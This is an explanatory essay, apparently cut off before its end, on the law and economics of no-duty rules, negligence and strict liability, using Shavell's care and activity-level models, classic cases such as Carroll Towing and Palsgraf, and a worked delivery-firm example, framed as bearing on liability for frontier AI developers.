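# How no-duty rules affect care, scale and speed under negligence and strict liability, and what this means for frontier AI

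## Care, amount of activity and the three liability rules

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation, or damages, from whoever caused the injury. In most accident cases the claim is for negligence, so the injured person must show that the injurer failed to take reasonable care. Sometimes a court dismisses the claim before considering this, however careless the injurer was, because the injurer owed no duty of care to people like the claimant or no duty for that kind of harm. A ruling or statute with this effect is a no-duty rule.

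No-duty rules matter for frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, because many of the people a model could injure have no contract with its maker. Whether the law should bar some of those people from suing depends partly on how developers would respond. Developers choose how carefully to work, such as how long to test a model before release, which economists call care. They also choose how much to do, such as how many AI agents to run, which economists call the activity level. The timing of a release doesn't fit neatly into either category. Liability affects care and activity level differently, and the standard account of the difference comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

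### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and damage. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out the English version as restated in 2026 for harm done by AI by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce saw no conceptual reason why the ordinary principles could not apply to such harm, though it expected outcomes to depend heavily on the facts.

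If a van hits a cyclist, the first question is duty, meaning whether the driver had a legal obligation to look out for cyclists. Nobody disputes that drivers do. The driver breached that duty if they failed to take reasonable care, for example by reading a text message. To prove causation, the cyclist has to show that this lapse led to the collision, which fails if an attentive driver would have hit the bicycle too. Damage means a loss that courts recognise, such as a broken leg. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* uses the American phrase "legally cognizable injury".

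The claimant must establish all four elements. Duty is the one a court can settle for a whole class of claims at once, without considering what any particular defendant did.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove a breach. In US product liability, for example, the Congressional Research Service explains that a person hurt by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without showing negligence, though the claimant must still show that the product was defective. Economic models use a simpler and harsher version, in which the injurer pays for all the harm its activity causes, whether or not there was a defect. The third rule is no liability, under which victims bear all their losses themselves. A no-duty rule puts the people it excludes in this position.

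### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 two men from a tug badly adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour, and six barges broke loose. One, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker whose propeller punched a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

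The tug's side was plainly at fault for the lines. What remained open was whether the barge's owner had also been careless, by leaving her unattended, and should therefore bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand answered that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the size L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

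B < P × L

Hand used this to explain why earlier decisions about absent bargees had differed, and did not claim that anyone could calculate it from the evidence. The danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but a barge also "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the owner should have had a man aboard in a busy wartime port during the short daylight hours of January, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

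Hand wrote the test as though the precaution would prevent the whole injury. Most precautions only make injury less likely, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its size. Hand also asked only whether someone should have been on the barge, not how many barges the owner should have kept in the harbour.

### Why courts sometimes deny a duty

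The classic reason for refusing a duty is fear of unlimited claims. *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931) concerned accountants who had certified the balance sheet of Stern, a rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over a million dollars, but the business was insolvent, and an employee had entered more than $700,000 of invented sales in the ledger. The accountants supplied thirty-two certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders but not knowing which ones. A company that had relied on one copy when lending Stern money sued the accountants after Stern went bankrupt, and a jury awarded it about $187,000.

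Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence but still rejected the negligence claim. He reasoned that if accountants owed lenders a duty of care, overlooking a single forgery might expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had certified a load of beans for a buyer they knew about, because the whole purpose of that certificate was for the buyer to rely on it. The accountants still owed lenders a duty not to commit fraud.

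So the lender could recover nothing even if a jury found the audit careless. Cardozo worried about the hazards of running an accountancy business if accountants were liable for such losses. That concern is separate from how the ruling would affect the quality or number of audits, which takes a model to work out.

### The model with care alone

The cleanest notation is in a later survey. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for what an injurer spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h for the harm if the accident happens. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The cost of accidents to society, counting prevention as a cost, is then

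x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At that point, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar, which amounts to applying Hand's test to each dollar of care.

Under strict liability the injurer pays for its precautions and pays h whenever there is an accident. Its expected costs are x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it chooses x*.

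Suppose that under negligence courts set due care, the level they require, at x*. An injurer that spends x* owes nothing when accidents happen, so it has no reason to spend more. An injurer that spends less is liable and bears the full expected cost, x + p(x)h. That is never lower than x* + p(x*)h, so it exceeds x*, and complying is cheaper. Both rules therefore produce optimal care, a result that Shavell credits to the economist John Prather Brown, who published it in 1973.

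If everyone knows the standard of care and complies with it, no court ever finds anyone negligent. Real courts often do, because people make mistakes and because judges and injurers sometimes disagree about what the standard requires.

### Adding the amount of activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, let the injurer choose how much to do as well as how carefully to do it. In the notation of the survey, z is the number of times the injurer engages in the activity and b(z) is the total benefit it gets from doing so. Care and expected harm arise each time, so society's net gain is

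b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

The best level of care is the same x* as before. The best amount of activity is the point at which the benefit of one more unit, written b′(z), has fallen to the full cost of that unit:

b′(z) = x* + p(x*)h

An injurer under strict liability pays both terms on the right and stops in the right place. An injurer under negligence pays for the care and then owes nothing, so it carries on until

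b′(z) = x*

The missing term, p(x*)h, is the harm that remains even when the injurer takes reasonable care. Victims bear it, and it plays no part in the injurer's decision. Shavell gives the example of a careful motorist who goes for a drive on a whim. Each extra mile puts pedestrians at a small risk, but the motorist is not liable for any resulting harm because he is driving properly.

Courts could in principle fix this by making the amount of activity part of the standard, so that driving too much would count as negligent however carefully one drove. Shavell argues that they usually don't because they would do it badly. A judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, which takes far more knowledge than deciding whether someone ran a red light. It would also be hard to prove how far anyone drove last year.

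Under negligence, injurers have no legal reason to get right anything that courts leave out of the standard of care, and mileage is only one example. Shavell's example in 1980 was a firm's research into safety technology. If courts do not ask how much of this research the firm did, it can be expected to do too little. In the survey he adds how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which no court can observe. Under strict liability, injurers have a reason to attend to all of these because they pay for the accidents that result.

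### A worked example

Shavell's article has no numerical example, but a small one helps show the size of the effects. A delivery firm can make up to twelve trips a day. Before any spending on care or payment for harm, the firm gains 11.5 from the first trip and 1 less from each further trip, down to 0.5 from the twelfth. Care costs 2 a trip and reduces expected harm to other people from 9 a trip to 4.

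Care is worth having, since it costs 2 and removes 5 of expected harm. By Hand's test a firm that omits it is negligent. A careful trip costs society 6 in all, 2 for the care and 4 for the harm that remains, so the trips worth making are the six whose gains run from 11.5 down to 6.5. (If nobody took care, only the first three would be worth making, and society would come out ahead by just 4.5.)

| | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
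|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm of a trip with care | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost to the firm of a trip without care | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Does it take care? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trips made | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Total gains from the trips | 54 | 70 | 72 |
| Total cost of care | 6 × 2 = 12 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0 |
| Total expected harm | 6 × 4 = 24 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 12 × 9 = 108 |
| **Net social gain** | 54 − 12 − 24 = **18** | 70 − 20 − 40 = **10** | 72 − 0 − 108 = **−36** |

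The difference of 8 between strict liability and negligence comes entirely from trips seven to ten. Their gains are 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, and each has a social cost of 6, so the net losses are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The firm still makes these trips under negligence because each one costs it only 2.

With no liability, the firm takes too little care and makes too many trips. Dropping the precaution saves it 20 on the first ten trips but costs other people 50. The firm also adds the last two trips, which bring gains of 1.5 and 0.5 but cause expected harm of 9 each. Society goes from a gain of 10 to a loss of 36, and the lack of care on the first ten trips accounts for 30 of the total fall of 46.

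The firm would rank the rules in the opposite order, because it keeps 18 under strict liability, 50 under negligence and 72 under no liability. Its victims lose nothing on average under strict liability, since damages cover the harm, but they lose 40 under negligence and 108 under no liability, where they cannot sue.

These magnitudes are specific to the example's numbers and don't show that care always matters more than activity. In general, the gap between strict liability and negligence depends on how much harm is left after due care. If the precaution in the example cut expected harm to 0.4 instead of 4, a careful trip would cost society 2.4, ten trips would be the right number, and the two rules would give the same result. Shavell (2024) uses this point to defend the courts' practice of asking how dangerous an activity is before they impose strict liability.

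The 1980 article also shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, courts limited to a negligence rule should demand more care than x*. Suppose a second precaution costs the delivery firm another 1 a trip and removes only 0.8 of expected harm, so it fails Hand's test. If a court required it anyway, the firm's cost would rise to 3 a trip, the firm would give up its tenth trip, and the net social gain would rise from 10 to 11.7. Each of the nine remaining trips wastes 0.2, but losing the tenth saves 3.5. Excessive care is thus a crude substitute for control over activity, and the net social gain is still well short of 18.

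### Sellers, strangers and customers

When the injurer is a business in a competitive market, the same result comes about through prices. Shavell's example is taxis. Under negligence, drivers who take due care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so competition holds fares down to the cost of running a cab with due care. The fare is then too low, passengers take too many rides, and pedestrians bear the accident losses. Under strict liability, the fare includes expected accident losses and demand falls. In the worked example, the twelve gains can be read as what twelve customers would pay for a delivery. Ten of them buy at a price of 2, and only six buy at a price of 6.

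All of this assumes that the victims are strangers to the business. If they are its customers, the effect of liability depends on what they know about the risk. Diners who know how likely each restaurant is to poison them will weigh that risk along with the price of the meal. A dirty kitchen will then lose customers even if nobody can sue it, so liability makes no difference to the outcome. If diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a kitchen that cleans up attracts no extra customers, so none will do so without liability, but a negligence rule is enough to fix this. If diners misjudge even the average, negligence still produces clean kitchens, but people eat out too much or too little. Only strict liability then leads to both clean kitchens and the right amount of eating out.

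A bystander, such as a pedestrian, has no such influence because he isn't the taxi company's customer. Of these mechanisms, only liability could make the company take his losses into account.

### What the comparison assumes

The ranking of strict liability first, negligence second and no liability last holds for accidents between strangers under several assumptions, some of which are unrealistic.

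Injurers have to know the risks. If the delivery firm believed that a careless trip caused expected harm of 5 instead of 9, then under strict liability it would skip the precaution, because 5 is less than 2 + 4, and would pay 9 a trip on average. Injurers also have to be able to pay. A firm with assets of 100 can lose no more than 100, whether its accident does 100 of harm or a million. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and direct regulation on these two problems, the chance that the injurer is never sued, and the cost of running the system.

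Both rules depend on accurate courts, but strict liability requires them to get less right. A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine what care was optimal and what care the injurer took. If a court applying negligence wrongly decided that the precaution in the example was not worth 2, it would require nothing of the firm, and the outcome would be the same as in the last column of the table. This advantage of strict liability shrinks when courts must also judge the victim's conduct.

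Shavell also sets aside risk aversion, litigation costs and the distribution of wealth. He assumes that all the gains from the activity go to the injurer or its paying customers. If other people get some of those gains for free, the six trips taken under strict liability may be too few.

The last assumption is that victims can do nothing to protect themselves. This fits people whose house is hit by a plane, but not pedestrians, who decide how carefully to cross the road and how far to walk.

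### When victims also choose

When victims' choices also matter, no liability rule leads both drivers and pedestrians to choose the right level of care and the right amount of activity. Under negligence, drivers take care but drive too much, while pedestrians, who bear their own losses, are careful and walk the right amount given the traffic. Under strict liability alone, victims always receive full compensation, so they have no financial reason to be careful. Courts therefore allow a defence of contributory negligence, which defeats the claim of a victim who was careless. With this defence, drivers drive the right amount, and pedestrians cross carefully but walk too much, because a careful pedestrian is always compensated.

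Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses can solve this problem. Drivers will choose the right mileage only if they bear the whole loss, and pedestrians will choose the right amount of walking only if they bear it too, but damages only move a single loss from one to the other. Solving the problem therefore requires a third party. Injurers could pay the state for the harm they cause while victims bear their own losses, or the government could tax the activity and leave negligence in place. In the delivery example, adding a tax of 4 a trip to the negligence rule would bring the firm back to six trips.

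With liability alone, the choice of rule depends on whose activity it matters more to restrain. Shavell thought this explained where courts impose strict liability, such as for ultrahazardous activities and keeping wild animals. In these cases the injurer is doing something distinctive and dangerous, while the victims are going about their ordinary lives, which nobody would want them to restrict. American courts also require the activity to be uncommon as well as highly dangerous, a condition the model does not support. Shavell (2018) calls this a serious mistake because it excludes common dangerous activities from strict liability.

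He acknowledged in 1980 that the theory could not explain why negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American and Western European law, because strict liability does better in the model at least as often as not. He suggested looking at factors he had left out, such as risk sharing, how easy each rule is to apply and, above all, the social cost of widening liability.

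## What the model predicts when some victims cannot sue

The delivery firm's table covers only the cases where everyone the firm hurts can sue and where nobody can. Most no-duty rules bar only some victims from suing. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, imagines a careless driver who runs over the owner of a small business. The owner can recover for the injury and the lost profits. Five employees also lose their jobs because the owner can no longer run the business. They get nothing, because American courts hold that drivers generally owe strangers no duty to protect them from purely financial losses.

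The driver still has to pay the owner, though, and driving carefully would have protected all six people. The employees' lack of a claim may make drivers less careful, depending on how the owner's claim compares with the cost of care and on details of negligence law that scholars still argue about.

### The delivery firm again

The firm's gain per trip still falls from 11.5 on the first trip to 0.5 on the twelfth, and care still costs 2 a trip and cuts expected harm from 9 to 4. Suppose now that people hit by the vans can sue (covered victims), but shops that lose trade when a crash closes their street cannot (excluded victims). Care cuts expected harm to covered victims from 3 to 2 and to excluded victims from 6 to 2, perhaps because it mostly prevents the big crashes that close streets. The best outcome for society is still six careful trips, with a net gain of 18.

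Under strict liability, a careful trip now costs the firm 4 (2 for care and 2 in damages) and a careless one costs it 3, so it stops taking care. It makes the nine trips whose gains run from 11.5 down to 3.5. Those trips gain 67.5 in total and cause harm of 81, so society loses 13.5.

Under negligence, the result also depends on whether the court counts harm to excluded victims when it decides how much care is reasonable. It depends too on whether a careless firm pays covered victims for all their harm or only for the harm that care would have prevented.

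Suppose the court counts harm to everyone when it decides whether to require care, and a careless firm pays for all the harm to covered victims. The court requires care, because care costs 2 per trip and prevents 5 in harm. The firm takes care, because 2 is less than the 3 in damages it would pay for a careless trip. It makes ten trips and society gains 10, the same result as when everyone could sue. The shops are no worse off for being unable to sue, because a firm that takes due care would not have owed them damages.

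If a careless firm pays only for the harm that care would have prevented, its damages fall to 1 a trip. Care would cost it 2 a trip, so it chooses to be negligent and pay the damages. It makes eleven trips, which bring in 71.5 and cause harm of 99, a net social loss of 27.5.

The court might also ignore the shops when it sets the standard of care. By its calculation, care then costs 2 and prevents only 1 in harm, so a firm that omits it is not negligent. The people hit by the vans can still sue, but they would lose. The firm therefore makes all twelve trips without care, and society loses 36, as it did with no liability.

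| | Strict liability | Negligence: court counts everyone, firm pays for all covered harm | Negligence: court counts everyone, firm pays for preventable covered harm | Negligence: court counts only covered victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm of a trip with care | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost to the firm of a trip without care | 3 | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| Does it take care? | No | Yes | No | No |
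| Trips made | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Total gains from the trips | 67.5 | 70 | 71.5 | 72 |
| Total cost of care | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm to covered victims | 27 | 20 | 33 | 36 |
| Harm to excluded victims | 54 | 20 | 66 | 72 |
| **Net social gain** | **−13.5** | **10** | **−27.5** | **−36** |
| Net social gain if everyone could sue | 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Strict liability was the best rule when everyone could sue, but when some victims cannot, it does worse than one form of negligence. Its total falls by 31.5, of which 27 comes from careless driving on nine trips and 4.5 from making three trips too many.

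In three of the four columns, the firm takes too little care because it takes only the care that would be right if the excluded victims did not exist. In Shavell's notation, with s added for the share of harm that falls on covered victims, the firm under strict liability minimises x + s·p(x)h. A court that counts only covered victims sets due care by minimising the same sum. A firm that pays only for preventable harm minimises x + s[p(x) − p(x*)]h, which gives the same level of care because p(x*) is fixed.

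They differ in how much a careless trip costs the firm (3, 1 or nothing), and so in how many trips it makes. Society loses 6.5 on the tenth careless trip, 7.5 on the eleventh and 8.5 on the twelfth.

### Do courts count people who cannot sue?

Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, argues that negligence law normally follows an alignment principle, under which courts set the standard of care using the same risks that a careless injurer has to pay for. He calls a difference between the risks counted in the standard and those counted in damages a misalignment. In the table, the court that ignores the shops is aligned, because it leaves their losses out of both.

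Porat illustrates the problem with emotional harm, for which courts rarely allow compensation. Suppose a precaution costs 7 and would reduce expected harm by 10, half of it emotional. If the court counts all the harm, an injurer who skips the precaution is negligent, because 7 is less than 10. If it counts only the harm for which victims can be compensated, he is not, because 7 is more than 5. Porat says he is not certain which method courts use.

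The court's choice does not change the injurer's care in that example. Even if the court counts all the harm, he would rather pay 5 in damages than spend 7 on the precaution. If the precaution cost 4, he would take it whichever choice the court made. The court's choice changes his care only when the precaution costs more than the covered harm it would prevent and less than the damages he would owe for omitting it. Both conditions can hold only if a careless injurer must pay for some harm that care would not have prevented, as in the second column of the table.

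In Geistfeld's more definite account, duty determines which risks the injurer has to guard against. If courts impose no duty to protect strangers from financial loss, the standard of care excludes that loss too. Efficient care includes every precaution that costs less than the physical, emotional and economic harm it prevents. Courts mostly require only the precautions that physical harm alone would justify, so the standard is usually too low. On this reading, a true no-duty rule belongs in the last and worst column.

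He traces this to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), an earlier opinion by Cardozo. The claimant there had to show that the railroad had wronged her, not just somebody else. In the vans example, a pedestrian with a broken leg cannot base a claim on the firm's carelessness towards the shops.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care "to the world at large" and that courts should cut off some claims later, at the stage of proximate cause, where they decide which consequences are too remote. In his example, sparks from a negligent railroad set fire to a haystack, and the fire burns down the owner's house and then the neighbour's. Only the owner could recover. Under Andrews's approach, a court could still count both houses when deciding how careful the railroad should have been. Geistfeld argues that an efficient system would work this way, but that courts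 chose to limit the duty itself.

When courts decide how much care was required, they sometimes count harm that they don't compensate. Most American states award nothing for the loss of life's pleasures when someone dies in an accident, but drivers are still expected to take the risk of killing people into account. Geistfeld cites New York City jury verdicts from 1984 to 1993, which averaged over $1 million for a wrongful death and over $3 million for brain damage. Porat accepts that the harm counted and the harm compensated are misaligned here, but thinks death is a special case because the main victim cannot be compensated. The example is also weak evidence about no-duty rules, since drivers owe a duty to the person they kill.

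Counting the excluded victims will not make a firm take care if damages are too low, so Geistfeld would add punitive damages and even criminal liability. In the delivery example, a careless firm pays damages of 1 a trip and would take care only if they more than doubled. American courts allow punitive damages only for serious misconduct, but knowingly paying compensation because it is cheaper than safety can qualify. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld a large punitive award on the finding that Ford had made this calculation about a defective car.

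Porat replies that courts do not routinely impose punitive damages in any of the misalignments he discusses. He also cites *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), in which the US Supreme Court held that juries cannot use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people who are not parties to the case. Evidence of that harm can still help show how reprehensible the conduct was. So a pedestrian's lawyer could mention the shops' losses, but could not ask the jury to include them in the award.

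Coleman (2012), in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, argues that Porat misunderstands negligence law, but leaves it to others to judge what Porat's article adds to economics. The firm's incentives would be the same whichever of them is right about the purpose of tort law.

Geistfeld's reading fits the doctrine better, at least for rulings that actually deny a duty, but it is less clear that juries reason this way. Geistfeld points out that most American jury instructions only ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and that at most five jurisdictions use wording consistent with a cost-benefit test. A juror who thinks a van was going too fast may not exclude the risk to shops. Studies by the economist Kip Viscusi suggest that jurors may also demand more care than a cost-benefit test would when people could be badly hurt. In the example, a jury that ignored the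 shops would require the precaution only if it weighed harm to pedestrians at more than twice its monetary value.

### What a careless firm has to pay for

Even if the court counts everyone, the firm in the example takes care only if carelessness makes it liable for all the harm to covered victims. The usual causation requirement limits liability to harm that reasonable care would have prevented. For example, a speeding driver isn't liable for an accident that would also have happened at a reasonable speed.

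Some economic models assumed that a careless injurer pays for every accident, even those that reasonable care would not have prevented. Liability then jumps as soon as care falls below the standard. In an illustration by Porat, an injurer creates an expected harm of 10, only half of it due to his negligence. If he is liable for all of it, skipping the precautions costs him 10 in expected damages when it should cost him 5. Porat credits Mark Grady, and Kahan's *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989), with showing that the jump disappears once courts limit liability to the harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

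When everyone can sue and courts make no mistakes, the jump makes no difference to behaviour. The firm in the example would pay 9 for a careless trip with the jump and 5 without it, and both are more than 2. The jump matters once some victims cannot sue, because it keeps the firm careful in the second column of the table.

In *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability Under the Negligence Rule*, Shavell (2024) proposes restoring the jump by making a careless driver liable for any accident that would not have happened if he had not been driving at all. His main reason is that proving what would have happened at a lower speed can be difficult or impossible, so careless drivers escape liability.

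His model has three states of the world. In the safe state no accident happens. In the risky state an accident happens only if the injurer is careless, and in the dangerous state it happens either way. He writes p_R and p_D for the probabilities of the risky and dangerous states, c for the cost of care and q for the chance that an injurer who ought to pay really does. Under the usual causation test, the injurer takes care only if

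q > c / (p_R·h)

Under the proposed test, harm in the dangerous state counts too, so the condition is easier to meet:

q > c / [(p_R + p_D)h]

Shavell's model is about injurers who escape being sued, but it also applies to a no-duty rule that removes the same share of claims, because the effect on the firm's liability is the same. In the delivery example, care costs 2 (c), harm in the risky state is 5 and harm in the dangerous state is 4. For care to be worthwhile, the firm must face claims for 40% of the preventable harm under the usual test, or about 22% of all the harm on a careless trip under the proposed one. The victims who can sue bear a fifth of the preventable harm and a third of all the harm, so the firm takes care only under the proposed test.

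The result does not depend on the delivery firm's numbers. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident causes losses of 100. The probability of an accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Moderate care gives the lowest sum of care costs and expected losses. Suppose a no-duty rule excludes some victims at random. If a careless injurer must pay for all the harm to the remaining victims, moderate care is still the injurer's cheapest option until the rule excludes 80% of the harm. If he must pay only for the harm that care would have prevented, it is the cheapest option until the rule excludes 40%.

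### When courts cannot tell which accidents were preventable

Claimants normally win if they show that their claim is more likely true than not. Porat explains that when causation is inherently hard to prove, this rule makes careless injurers pay nothing if the probability that carelessness caused an injury is systematically below 50%, and pay for every injury if it is systematically above 50%.

This can move the delivery firm from one column of the table to another. Suppose each accident does the same amount of harm, and nobody can tell which ones care would have prevented. For people hit by the vans, the chance that care would have prevented the accident is one in three, so none of them can prove causation. The firm pays nothing and makes twelve careless trips, and society loses 36, even though the court counted everyone's harm when it set the standard. The shops, which cannot sue, could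 have proved causation because care would have prevented two-thirds of their losses.

If care prevented more than half of the accidents to pedestrians, every injured pedestrian would recover full damages. The firm would then pay for all the harm to covered victims, as in the second column. So an exclusion can change nothing even without Shavell's reform, if the precaution prevents most accidents to the people who can sue and courts award full damages on a balance of probabilities.

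Stremitzer and Tabbach describe the more exact alternative, in which damages match the probability that carelessness caused the harm. An injurer then bears exactly the consequences of falling below due care. That is ideal if everyone can sue, but when the shops cannot, the firm pays 1 a trip and takes no care. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, also finds that the causation requirement can produce too much care or too little, depending on the probabilities.

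### Care that comes in small amounts

In the example, the firm either takes care or doesn't, so it may still take care when the law excludes a few victims. But drivers can adjust their care gradually, slowing down by one mile an hour at a time. At the right speed, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of harm. If victims who can sue bear 90% of that harm, a firm that pays only for preventable accidents saves just 90 cents in damages, so it spends slightly less on care. The firm therefore takes less care as soon as the law excludes any victims, and less still as their share of the harm grows.

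By contrast, a firm that must pay for all covered harm if it falls short of the standard meets it in full while the exclusions are small, because even a small shortfall would make it liable for unavoidable accidents as well. Once the exclusions are large enough that paying for the covered harm is cheaper than meeting the standard, its care drops suddenly. Under these conditions, a no-duty rule could look harmless for years until a modest extension caused care to fall.

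Precautions also differ in whether the firm pays for them on every trip, like driving slowly, or once, like fitting better brakes. Tabbach (2011), in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity Under the Negligence Rule*, finds that with one-off precautions, injurers still take due care when courts get damages slightly wrong. When the cost of care rises with each trip, the causation requirement harms society if courts systematically misjudge the harm. A no-duty rule resembles a systematic underestimate of harm, so it looks more likely to weaken precautions that cost money on every trip.

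The incentive to fit brakes weakens less because one purchase covers every trip. Suppose brakes reduced harm by the same amount for a single daily cost. Each trip would then add no safety cost, with or without them. If the firm paid only for preventable harm to covered victims, it would keep 71.5 − 11 = 60.5 without the brakes and 72 minus their cost with them, so it would fit them if they cost less than 11.5 a day. A smaller firm would have less reason to fit them.

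### Precautions that help only the excluded

Everything so far concerns shared precautions, which protect covered and excluded victims together. A spark guard on Andrews's railroad would have been shared because it would have saved both houses, whereas a firebreak between the houses would have helped only the neighbour.

Suppose the delivery firm, already driving carefully, could spend another 0.5 a trip on clearing crashes quickly, which would cut the shops' remaining losses from 2 to 0.5. This would be well worth doing, but under strict liability the firm would pay 0.5 and save nothing, so it would not do it. Nor would it do so under negligence if courts counted only covered victims, or if it paid only for preventable harm, because quick clearance prevents no harm to pedestrians.

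No version of negligence preserves this precaution once courts limit liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless, as Geistfeld explains the law does. Without that limit, the remaining version would preserve it. If the court counted everyone and any carelessness made the firm liable for all covered harm, a slow tow truck would expose the firm to damages of 2 a trip, and it would pay the 0.5. Under the limit, the pedestrian cannot win by proving that the tow truck was slow.

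A firm might even spend money to move harm from people who can sue to people who cannot. Under strict liability, the firm would pay up to 1 per trip for a detour that reduces harm to pedestrians, who can sue, by 1 but increases harm to the shops, which cannot, by 3.

### Excluded customers and excluded strangers

The shops get nothing from the deliveries, so the firm has no reason to reduce their losses. Suppose instead that the victims who cannot sue are the customers who ordered the parcels, and that they bear the same harm of 6 on a careless trip and 2 on a careful one. If they know how careful the firm is, they will pay 6 less for a careless delivery and 2 less for a careful one, so the firm bears their losses through lower prices even though they cannot sue.

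Under strict liability towards everyone else, a careful trip then costs the firm 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and a careless one 3 + 6 = 9. The firm takes care and makes six trips, which is the best outcome. Under every version of negligence, it takes care but makes eight trips, because the price makes up for the claims that some victims cannot bring, but the firm still pays nothing for the harm that careful trips cause to covered victims.

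Customers who know only the average risk across all firms, like Shavell's diners, will pay a firm the same whether or not it is careful. Their losses then limit how many delivery trips firms make but don't make firms more careful. If every firm is careless, customers expect 6 of harm and cut what they will pay by 6. Under strict liability a careless trip now costs 3 + 6 = 9, so firms make only three trips, all of them careless.

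| Net social gain when the excluded victims are: | Strangers | Customers who know this firm's risk | Customers who know only the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −13.5 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Negligence: court counts everyone, firm pays for all covered harm | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Negligence: court counts everyone, firm pays for preventable covered harm | −27.5 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Negligence: court counts only covered victims | −36 | 16 | 0 |

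A no-duty rule therefore does the most damage when it excludes strangers. Denying claims to well-informed customers changes little about safety, although it changes who bears the loss from an accident. Denying claims to customers who can't tell good firms from bad ones still removes care in three of the four rows, but it doesn't lead to a social loss in this example because those customers buy less.

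### When no duty really does remove the incentive

A no-duty rule removes the incentive to take care when it bars suits by everyone a precaution would protect, those people are strangers to the firm, and the firm has no other reason to protect them. The slow tow truck is an example.

For shared precautions, the claim is true only if care costs more than the damages it would save the firm. Under strict liability, those damages equal the preventable harm to covered victims. They are the same under negligence if the firm pays only for preventable harm or the court ignores excluded victims. If the court counts all victims and a careless firm must pay for all covered harm, the firm skips care only when care costs more than all of that harm. These comparisons assume that the firm can pay the damages.

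A firm can also take care and still do too much. Suppose care in the delivery example cost 0.8 a trip instead of 2. Under strict liability, the firm would take care with or without the shops' claims, since 0.8 + 2 is less than 3. But without those claims it would make nine trips when seven would be best, because it would not pay for the harm that careful driving still does to the shops. Under negligence, it would make eleven trips whether or not the shops could sue.

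Finally, injurers sometimes protect other people while protecting themselves. In another of Porat's examples, a driver who slows from 30 to 25 miles an hour loses time worth 10, but reduces the risk to other people by 8 and the risk to himself by 7. With no liability, he would not slow down. Under strict liability, he would slow down as long as the people able to sue bore more than 3 of the 8, so a no-duty rule could exclude more than half of the harm to others without changing how he drives. A delivery company also has some reason of its own to avoid crashes, because it has to replace its damaged vans.

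## The argument that no-duty rules should subsidise useful activities

In the delivery example, all the gains from a trip go to the firm or to customers who pay for it. Many activities also benefit people who pay nothing. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a railroad that expands its service to a town. The townspeople may gain more than the railroad earns from them, because it doesn't know how much each would pay. The railroad ignores this extra gain when it decides how much service to offer, just as a careful driver ignores the remaining risk to pedestrians when deciding how much to drive.

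Hylton (2006), in *Duty in Tort Law*, argues that some no-duty rules encourage activities that do outsiders much more good than harm. People would otherwise do too little of these activities. Removing the duty of care makes the activities cheaper, so people do more of them.

### Taxing an activity, leaving it alone or subsidising it

Hylton tries to explain why courts mostly apply negligence, a puzzle Shavell left open in 1980. Due care never prevents all harm, so under Shavell's model strict liability seems preferable for almost every activity. Hylton argues that the model leaves out external benefits, meaning gains to outsiders that prices don't reflect.

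Someone who takes due care under a negligence rule doesn't pay for the harm he still causes or get paid for the benefits to outsiders. If the harm and the benefits are about equal, they cancel out and he does roughly the right amount of the activity. Negligence is then the best rule, because it doesn't change how much he does.

If an activity harms others much more than it benefits them, people do too much of it, and strict liability works like a tax. The tax is imperfect because it charges people for all the harm they cause without crediting them for the benefits, but Hylton thinks it brings the amount of activity closer to the right level than negligence would. If the benefits are much larger than the harm, people do too little of the activity even under negligence. A no-duty rule then works like a subsidy, because they no longer have to spend money on care. Hylton would prohibit conduct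 that does more harm than good at any scale, such as driving against the traffic on a highway.

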